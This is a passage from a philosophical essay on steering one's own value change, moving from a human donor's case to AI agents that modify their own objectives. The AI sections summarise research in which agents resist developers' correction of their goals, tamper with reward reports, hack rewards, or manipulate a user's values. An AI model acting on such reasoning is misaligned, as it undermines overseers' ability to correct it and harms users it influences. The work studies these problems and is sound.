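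Planning is still possible. The donor can choose her clinic over an equally good charity because she expects to grow attached to it, and then do its accounts because someone has to. But she needs a motive for the daily work other than the attachment she hopes to form, and by 50 she may no longer have one.

### Acting as believers do

Pascal's *Pensées* contains the most famous advice on acquiring an attitude indirectly. Pascal argues that we should bet on God's existence because we would be staking something finite for a chance of infinite happiness. He imagines an unbeliever who accepts the argument but replies that he is made so that he cannot believe. More proofs won't help, Pascal tells him, because his passions are the obstacle. Pascal advises him to copy people who once had the same difficulty by taking holy water and having masses said, which "will naturally make you believe, and deaden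 your acuteness". The unbeliever says this is what he fears, and Pascal asks what he has to lose.

Someone who follows Pascal's advice and trains himself to believe in God could lose the ability to notice that he has made a mistake. Pascal can dismiss this risk because he offers an infinite reward, but a donor to a clinic has no such reward to set against it. Years of loyal service might make her slow to see that the clinic is treating people badly. She can protect herself by having someone with no attachment to the clinic check its results every few years.

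In another respect the donor's task is easier than the unbeliever's. If the unbeliever comes to believe and remembers that the holy water caused it, he has a reason to doubt his belief. An attachment can more easily survive knowing how it began. A woman who took up running because her doctor advised it for her blood pressure may now love it, and remembering the advice gives her no reason to love it less.

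The kind of practice Pascal recommends can make an activity familiar and build a habit, as it did with handwashing in West Bengal, but it may not give anyone something new to care about. Practice also works slowly if the person never enjoys it.

Choosing one's company or occupation may change values more deeply, but it is less precise. Pettigrew's police recruit wanted the job and came to value conformity as well. A donor who joins a clinic's board may pick up her colleagues' devotion to the patients, or she may come to care about the annual gala and their rivalry with a nearby hospital. She can choose whom to spend time with, but has less control over which of their concerns she adopts. If she later moves to another city, she loses the people who sustained her new attachment.

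*Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020), an analysis of pooled longitudinal data, found that people's personalities tend to change in the direction they want. The effect was among the smallest for agreeableness, the trait that includes warmth and concern for others. Over 16 weeks, people with strong goals grew by about 0.05 standard deviations more than people with average goals, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. At the same pace for three years, the gain would be about half a standard deviation, but 16 weeks of data don't show whether people keep up that pace. People who badly want to change may also differ from others in ways that would have changed them anyway. These results concern traits, not values, but they give the donor no support for a figure as high as 80%.

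### Acting on a partial grasp

Ullmann-Margalit doubted that ordinary decision theory applies to choices that change a person's values. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. For small decisions, deliberating is pointless. In her view, a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes simply picks one (Oxford University Press, 2021).

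A big decision, such as whether to have a child or become a monk, is transformative and hard or impossible to reverse. Ullmann-Margalit calls it opting if the person is fully aware of this when she decides and remains haunted by the life she turned down. Because the person who chooses and the person who lives with the choice have different values, Ullmann-Margalit thought reasons might not settle the choice, much as Paul later did. In an earlier essay, *Opting*, she contrasted opting with converting and drifting. A drifter reaches the new life through small steps and never faces the decision.

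Callard (2018), in *Aspiration*, argues that most people acquire new values gradually and by their own effort. In her account of becoming a parent, as Thomason's review of the book describes it, people who are considering parenthood imagine it, read about it and spend time with other people's children, with many fits and starts. They say "let's go for it" partway through this process. According to a piece titled "Aspiration" in The Philosophers' Magazine, Ullmann-Margalit and Paul both assume that the agent's reasoning ends in a decision to be changed, and that the change then unfolds by itself. Callard thinks the agent keeps reasoning and working during the change.

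One of Callard's examples is a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate music for its own sake. She can't yet hear what a music lover hears, so she can't act for the music lover's reasons, but she isn't just after a good grade either. Callard says the student acts on a proleptic reason, one that appeals to her as she is now but that she regards as a defective version of a better reason she hopes to grasp later. She can rationally act on it even though her idea of her goal is partly wrong.

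Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, finds this "more baffling than enlightening". He complains that Callard's aspirants only respect what they pursue intellectually and don't desire it. Someone who already enjoys a few pieces of music has an ordinary reason to want to hear more in them, so we may not need a special type of reason to explain why she enrols. This is a fair criticism of Callard's theory of reasons, but she could still be right that acquiring a value takes years of effort and begins with an incomplete understanding of it.

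The donor could aspire to loyalty. She already cares about the clinic's patients, and if she watches a colleague who has served the clinic for twenty years, she may suspect that he understands something about them that she doesn't. Aspiring to pride in keeping pledges is harder if she considers it a slightly silly motive. Unlike Callard's student, who thinks that music lovers understand music better than she does, the donor expects proud pledge-keepers to send the money but doesn't think they understand giving better than she does.

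Aspiring to a value and steering by the current-values standard also treat disagreement between earlier and later selves differently. The music student expects to defer to her later self about music, whereas the donor still ranks her possible later selves by what she wants at 30. If the donor aspires to loyalty, she has to allow that her loyal later self might correct her about what the clinic is worth.

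### When the use has gone

The donor wants to be proud of keeping her pledges because that pride will lead her to give money to strangers. At 50 she will no longer care whether strangers get the money, so if she still thinks of her pride as a tool for helping them, she will presumably let it go. The plan works only if by then she wants to keep her word for its own sake.

We can add this to the earlier calculation, in which success was worth 50 more than drift and the effort subtracted 10. Let π be the chance that the pride, once she has it, outlasts her sympathy. Steering then gains her

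$$0.8 \times \pi \times 50 - 10$$

If π is 100%, this is 30, as before. At 60% it is 14, the same as an attempt at preservation with a 30% chance of success. At 25% she gains nothing.

π is hard to estimate. The handwashing habit lasted better than the gym habit after the rewards stopped, but in both cases people had lost only the payment, and washing and exercise were still good for them. The donor, however, will have lost her reason for caring whether her gifts do any good. Giving What We Can's donation records are a more direct warning, since signing its pledge evidently doesn't make most people proud enough to keep recording their gifts.

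If the donor takes lasting pride in keeping her word for its own sake, she may go on paying the charity named in her pledge for years after it stops achieving anything. She therefore needs a motive that survives the loss of her sympathy but ends when the money stops helping anyone. If she sees the pride only as a tool, she will drop it once she loses her sympathy, even if the money is still helping people.

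Devotion to the clinic's patients comes closer to what she needs, because someone who cares about the patients also cares whether the clinic is helping them. If she prefers to rely on pride, she should make an adjustable promise, such as a pledge to give a tenth of her income to whichever charity an independent evaluator recommends each year. She would then have to change charities to keep her word whenever the recommendation changed.

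### Steering or resignation

Elster's *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. This is an adaptive preference, a desire that has shifted, without deliberate choice, to fit what is available. Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition contrasts the fox with Stoics and Buddhists, who want their desires to fit the world and deliberately train themselves to achieve this. Elster calls this character planning. The fox's desires instead change through a drive that works "behind his back".

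The donor might be planning her values, or she might be like the fox, who disparages the grapes because he can't reach them. She expects to lose her sympathy for strangers and is adjusting to this twenty years in advance. Starting early doesn't prove that she is planning, since people can lose interest in a job the week before an interview they expect to fail. If she begins to say at 30 that sympathy for strangers is sentimental and that everyone grows out of it, she is behaving like the fox. If she is planning, she still thinks that keeping her sympathy would be best, and she chooses pride or loyalty because she doesn't expect to be able to keep it.

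She can test herself by imagining that someone offers her an easy and reliable way to keep her sympathy. If she would accept at once, her present values are intact and she is choosing a second-best option. If she looks for reasons to refuse, she has probably already started to resign herself to the change.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, proposes another difference, which is that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. For example, a fox who scorns these grapes but still loves sweet fruit, and has learned nothing new about how the grapes taste, has incoherent preferences. The donor would have a similar problem if she came to think that distant strangers were none of her business but was still angry at people who ignored a famine. But coherence isn't enough to show that a change was character planning, because a woman who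 has stopped caring about anyone outside her family may have coherent preferences that she reached through resignation.

The donor should also be able to name the other values she considered and explain why she rejected them. But even a deliberate choice may be bad by her standard. A Stoic who wants only to be content with whatever happens might advise her to learn to love comfort, since she is already heading that way. That would be a plan for her character, but strangers would benefit no more than if she had let herself drift.

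She has to apply these tests at 30 because, if the steering works, the loyal woman she becomes by 50 may not want her old sympathy back.

### Who wants to change

People may be unwilling to alter what they value even if they can. In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin's *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. They were much less willing to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits by how fundamental people considered them, with reflexes and rote memory lowest and empathy and kindness highest. The donor would be changing a trait of the kind people considered most fundamental.

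The economist Robin Hanson concluded on his blog Overcoming Bias that few people want to improve their empathy. *Wanting to Improve (but not artificially)* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2009) objects that refusing a pill is different from refusing to improve. In the first study, participants could say that they would take a pill to get better at something, that they wished they were better but wouldn't take a pill, or that they didn't wish to be better. Lack of a wish to improve explained only 25% of their reluctance to take a pill, while fear of changing who they fundamentally were explained 40%. This fear was greater for more fundamental traits.

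Hanson replied that he would like to see data on other ways of improving. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) later provided some in *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement*. They asked 293 Americans about a programme to increase empathy in a 13-year-old bully, who would either take a pill or play a video game every day for four weeks. Support for requiring all children to take part in such a programme was 43 points higher for the game than for the pill. The method evidently matters a great deal to people, although they may judge compulsory treatment for children differently from a change they would make in themselves.

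But pills don't fully explain why people are less willing to change their moral traits. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 participants how much they wanted to change each of their traits, and asked 958 people who knew them well how much they wanted the participants to change. The questions didn't mention drugs. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after the researchers accounted for the participants' current levels of each trait.

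*What's In It for Me?*, a 2025 preprint describing four studies with 966 participants in Britain, tested several explanations. Participants thought they were already highly moral, and that other improvements would do more for their happiness and their goals. They didn't think moral traits were harder to change. They may still have moral ambitions. *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* asked 1,818 people to describe one change that would make them more moral, and the most common answer was to become more compassionate.

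Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, presented a representative sample of 5,556 Americans with hypothetical technologies, varying the benefit, risk and purpose at random. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for human enhancement technologies* (2026), about 28% would not adopt one at any level of benefit. Their refusal had much more to do with the technology being described as an enhancement than with its risks.

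Riis and colleagues' participants also became more interested in a drug when an advertisement presented it as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, and they no longer preferred to enhance the less fundamental traits. The donor might similarly find it easier to accept her new loyalty if she thinks of it as bringing out something that was always in her. But the advertisement increased people's interest without changing the drug, so her feeling of being true to herself is weak evidence that she has chosen well.

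The people in these surveys could also refuse and expect to stay roughly as they were. If the donor refuses to steer how her values change because she doesn't want to become someone else, she will become someone else anyway, with less influence over who that is.

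## Artificial agents that can influence their own objectives

The donor can change her values only through practice, the company she keeps and time, but a computer program might be able to rewrite its objective with a single command. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would usually refuse to do so, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. His argument is one case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to use some of the same means. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow lists desire preservation among those means, along with self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

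### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when Omohundro's argument holds. At each step, the agent in their model chooses an action and its utility function for the next step. It can change itself in any way at any time, or stay as it is. The utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, based on everything that has happened so far, and future scores are discounted by a factor γ.

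Everitt and colleagues compare three agents. The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but foresees how its altered self would act. It values an action a at

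$$Q_t(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma\,V_t^{\pi'}(h')\big]$$

Here h is the history so far, h′ is the history after the agent acts and makes its next observation, and u_t is the agent's present utility function. The policy π′ is the rule the agent will use to choose actions after any change it makes to itself. V is the total discounted utility the agent expects once it follows π′, still measured by u_t.

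The ignorant agent corresponds to a naive person, and the realistic agent to a sophisticated person who applies the current-values standard. The hedonistic agent gives all the weight to its later values, like a person with λ = 0 in the model of chosen preferences.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and values winning. Because of a bug, it can submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. To put numbers on this, suppose good play earns an average of 0.6 a step and careless play 0.1, and that γ is 0.9, so a steady 0.6 is worth 6 in total.

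| | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of setting its utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant agent | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic agent | 6 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent's 1.5 is the sum of 0.6 for the present move and 0.9 for the later moves, which its altered self would play carelessly because it would have no reason to win.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A hedonistic agent can do no better than giving itself the maximum score for everything. An ignorant agent is indifferent between altering itself and staying the same, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, it will only adopt policies that choose equally good actions by that function, at least in the situations it reaches.

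The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent is still choosing well by its original standard and considers a successor that would respond badly to some observation. In the model, every observation has some chance of occurring, so switching to that successor has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy. The agent therefore rejects the successor, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent may still accept harmless changes, such as faster code.

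Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues don't claim that such an agent would be safe. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted it to improve its goals by learning, it might turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It might also tamper with the chess program to make it report wins, since that wouldn't require changing its utility function.

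### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that abandoning a goal is never instrumentally irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to whatever goals it has. A chess program that gives up the goal of winning will win fewer games, but by then winning is no longer its goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

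The natural reply is that the program still has the goal of winning when it decides whether to give that goal up, and giving it up is a poor way to win. This is true of the realistic agent, which compares 6 with 1.5 before it acts. But Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent chooses whatever brings the highest total over the whole future. An agent that cared only about its present move would not have this reason to protect its goal. Southan and colleagues may therefore be right that instrumental rationality alone doesn't guarantee goal preservation, even if many agents would preserve their goals.

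In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one commenter suspected that the dispute was only about words. The commenter thought the AI systems to fear are those that want something the way Gandhi wants to avoid murder, whether or not we call it a goal. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the paper's argument reassuring, but it leaves open how many AI systems will want anything that way, which depends on how people build and train them.

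*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies another gap in such arguments. Self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals but not with all of them taken together. Likewise, preserving one goal may use up resources that the agent needs for the others, just as the donor may find that keeping her sympathy requires giving up too much.

### If the agent can't stay the same

In the model by Everitt and colleagues, the agent can keep its utility function by choosing it again, and nobody else can change it. The proof depends on this because it compares every worse successor with the option of carrying on as before. A real system may not have that option, since its hardware may fail or it may change a little with everything it learns.

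The next step is an inference from the model and not a result that Everitt and colleagues prove. Let R be the set of utility functions that the agent could have at the next step, and suppose that its present function u₁ isn't one of them. The realistic agent then chooses an action a and a successor function v to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_1(h')+\gamma\,V_1^{\pi_v}(h')\big],\qquad v\in R$$

where π_v is the policy of an agent with utility function v. This is the same rule as before with a shorter list of options. The agent used to preserve its goal because no successor was better than its present self. Without that option, it picks the best successor it can reach, judged by the utility function it has now.

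Suppose a failing memory chip is about to corrupt the chess agent's goal. Depending on how it stores its data, the agent could end up valuing captured pieces, long games or nothing in particular. By its present standard, these successors would earn an average of 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1 a step, respectively. The total values of the options, including 0.6 for the present move, are 4.65, 2.4 and 1.5. The realistic agent therefore stores its data so that it will come to value captured pieces, although it would refuse this change if it could keep its present goal. The donor compares W for different successors in the same way, but is uncertain whether steering will work.

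The agent no longer has a guarantee that every later choice will be as good as the one its original policy would have produced. Like the donor, it therefore has to consider whether its successor will keep the new goal.

An agent may sometimes lose nothing by changing its goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for any policy, there is a utility function that is maximized only by following that policy. If the chess agent could come to value playing exactly as its present self would have played, it would keep winning even though it no longer cared about winning. The donor's pride in keeping her pledges works in a similar way. But the new goal is only as good as the policy it refers to.

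An agent that follows this rule is no easier to correct. If its developers are changing its goal because they made a mistake, it has a reason to influence what they change it to. If it could keep its goal, the same rule would give it a reason to resist the correction altogether.

### When leaving the code alone changes the plan

An AI can also come to disagree with its earlier self without any change to its code. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities, that gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1+t). In Strotz's work, this kind of discounting leads agents to abandon their earlier plans.

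In one example, an agent will have to choose on Tuesday between a reward of 16 units that day and one of 30 units on Wednesday. On Monday it prefers to wait for the larger reward, which it values at 10, compared with 8 for the smaller one. By Tuesday it values the larger reward at 15 and the smaller at 16, so it takes the smaller one.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that such an agent would treat its future selves partly as other agents, and might change its preferences to make them cooperate. It could replace its weights with

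$$\frac{1}{1+t+m}$$

where m is the time since it made the change. If it does this on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. The 16 units are then worth 8 and the 30 units 10, exactly as they were the day before, so it waits. To carry out Monday's plan, the agent has to alter its utility function. A rule against ever altering it would protect the code and let the plan fail.

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AI might leave its preferences alone. Its creators may have prevented it from changing them, or it may have easier ways to constrain what it does later. It may also dislike the change itself. They compare this to a person who wants to marry someone extremely charitable but is annoyed when their partner puts strangers first. The person could wish the annoyance away, but might feel that not minding neglect would change too much about who they are.

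The new weights also depend on a clock. According to relativity, less time passes for a traveller moving close to the speed of light than for someone who stays behind. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that a later self could choose its speed to get the weights it prefers. The Giving Pledge has a similar problem, since a successor can follow a commitment to the letter and still defeat its purpose.

### Removing the reason to steer

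Developers may want a system that learns better values from people without trying to control what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows why this is difficult. He imagines an agent that thinks it equally likely that the right thing to do is to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which is right before acting.

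If the agent judges its future actions by its present mixture of values, it won't ask. Asking is equally likely to lead to one cake or three deaths. The agent currently values each cake or death at 0.5, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the three deaths, which are worth 1.5.

Armstrong corrects this by having the agent judge each outcome by the values that would be correct in that case. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But if it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, and it again prefers not to ask.

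Armstrong's solution is to make the agent's confidence that certain values are correct obey the Reflection principle, whatever the agent does. An agent that knows it will be told "cake" should already value cake, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. Armstrong shows that the principle has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Otherwise the agent could still avoid hearing, for example, that the right option is whichever one is harder. But he admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

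He therefore proposes a simpler agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from u to v, the agent receives a compensating adjustment, so that its new total is

$$v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u)$$

apart from constants left over from earlier changes. The first expectation is how much v it expects to achieve if the change goes through, and the second is how much u it would have achieved if something had blocked the change. If these are 4 and 10, its expected total after the change is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, the same as if it had kept its old values. It therefore has no reason to prevent the change, hurry it or influence which values it gets.

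This agent acts as if its present values will last, even though it knows they won't. Suppose it can raise u by 5 now or by 6 after the change. It waits for the larger increase, but after the change it pursues v instead and never raises u. The naive donor makes the same mistake with her savings account. A developer may accept that waste to get an agent that doesn't interfere with its own correction.

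Armstrong acknowledges other drawbacks. The agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. It also has no reason to protect the machinery that updates its values, and it might build other agents without that machinery. The inference about steering therefore applies only to agents that foresee a change, judge their successors by their present values, and receive no compensation for the difference.

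### Choosing what to learn from

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely in similar situations. If training also shapes the program's aims, each reward could shift them a little in a direction that nobody chose. A program with mixed motives might then be able to guide this change by seeking out situations where helping people earns rewards, much as the donor joins her clinic. This is still speculative, because it isn't clear how rewards shape a trained program's aims. An outsider might also find it hard to tell whether the program was strengthening a good motive.

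A simpler approach is for the program to check each experience before learning from it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses this check to reduce reward hacking, in which a program collects high rewards without doing what its designers intended. The method implements Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent.

When a reward differs from what the program expected, the method trains two temporary copies, one with the new experience and one without. It then estimates how well each copy would do over the next n steps with the score

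$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

R is the program's current prediction of the reward for action a in situation s, and Q is its current estimate of everything that follows. The program learns from the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. The program first needs some training on experiences without reward hacking, so that it has a reasonable standard to apply.

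Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four small grid worlds and on three simulated robots. In one grid world, the program should push a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives it 5 points each time it steps there, and this leads it to push the box down instead. In another, it should water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every tomato look watered. One robot is an arm that can get 50 points by holding its tip in a small hidden region instead of reaching for its target.

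The ordinary learning programs exploited these faults. In all seven environments, the program with the check performed the intended task about as well, on average over ten runs of each, as a program trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, it did much better than a program that stopped learning after its initial training, so the check didn't simply stop the program from learning.

Most of this success may have come from a stable standard rather than from checking experiences. Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the reward predictions after the initial training and letting the program learn from all its experiences. This worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven environments. The check made the clearest difference in a grid world where the program can take a forbidden shortcut without losing points when its supervisor is absent. With frozen predictions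 and no check, nine of the ten runs there did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward.

Looking far enough ahead was also important. Comparing the program just before and after a single small update didn't reliably prevent reward hacking, because by the time the program's behavior changed, its estimates already favored the new behavior. Gandhi has the same problem if he judges each pill by the values he has after taking the previous one. The full method predicts the result of many updates and judges it by the standard the program had before any of them.

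The method can't correct a standard that is wrong from the start, and it may protect a wrong value that the program learned in its initial training. If the score is never off by more than 5 points, the program will reject any experience that would lower its true performance by more than 10 points, but it may accept smaller losses. In the tomato world, the method also needed a model of the environment that the bucket couldn't distort. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as without the method.

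These experiments test whether the program can preserve its values, since it can always discard an experience and go on as before. To test whether it can steer how its values change, researchers would have to remove that option, so that every available update changed what the program valued, and see whether it could choose the least harmful one. The reward predictions and the rest of the score would have to stay fixed during each comparison, as they do in this method.

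### When the changing values belong to people

An AI may also affect the values of the people it works for. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this case. In the model, each person has a reward function that describes how much they value what the AI does, and this function can change on its own or because of the AI's actions.

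In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure, which is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure is worth 100. An AI that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction over time will convert him if it plans for three or more steps. Planning for only one step wouldn't always prevent such influence. The AI might still show clickbait, for example, because clickbait gets an immediate reward and damages the user's trust only later.

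Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding what the AI should do.

| Standard | Values that count | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | The AI may make people easier to please |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections to being changed don't count |
| Initial | Those the person has at the start | The AI may lock in early values or leave the person unhappy |
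| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | The AI may be able to do very little |
| Myopic | Present ones, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still influence people for a quick gain |
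| Privileged | One set that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| Unanimous | All those the person could come to have, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Often the AI can only do nothing |

The initial standard is the current-values standard applied by someone else. Carroll and colleagues illustrate its problem with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will hate it. An AI that follows his initial values will push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though by then he values each further step at −10. Similarly, an agent that uses its present values to choose its future ones could produce a successor that is dissatisfied with what it has to do.

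The unanimous standard, which looks safest because it protects every possible self, can favour drift if we apply it to an agent choosing its own successors. Carroll and colleagues don't apply it this way. Doing nothing always passes the test, and for the donor doing nothing means coming to care about comfort. The comfortable woman would presumably object to being steered towards the clinic, so she could veto it. The standard protects people from interference when their values would otherwise be acceptable, but it gives them little help when the problem is how their values would change on their own.

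Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to choose between acting very cautiously and making difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their examples are simple and assume that the AI knows exactly how people's values will change. In practice it would have to learn this, but they point out that a person's different selves would still disagree even if the AI knew everything about them.

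### What a language model's answers can't tell us

Unlike a chess program, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) can answer when asked how it feels about a change to its goals. Its answer alone is not strong evidence for Omohundro if it says it would rather keep its values, or against him if it says it would welcome correction.

The model may be repeating what people have written about losing their values or about AI. Its later training may also have taught it which answer people like. Carroll and colleagues note that developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of finished answers, which can reward flattery and hiding information. A model trained this way could learn to say that it welcomes correction, regardless of what it would do if it could influence how it was corrected.

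Even a sincere preference wouldn't show that the model is like the realistic agent, which has a goal that extends into the future, predicts how a change would affect its later behavior, and acts accordingly. A model might express a preference about its values in one conversation without doing any of these things in its other work. Its answer also might not be enough to tell why it would accept a change. An agent that is unsure of its values may welcome correction because it expects to learn something, while Armstrong's indifferent agent accepts it because it expects to lose nothing by it.

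Researchers could learn more by giving a model choices whose consequences it can predict and checking whether it gives up other things it values to keep a particular aim. To find out whether it would steer changes to its aims, they would also need to include cases in which it can't keep that aim, and see whether it chooses among the remaining aims based on what it valued at the start.
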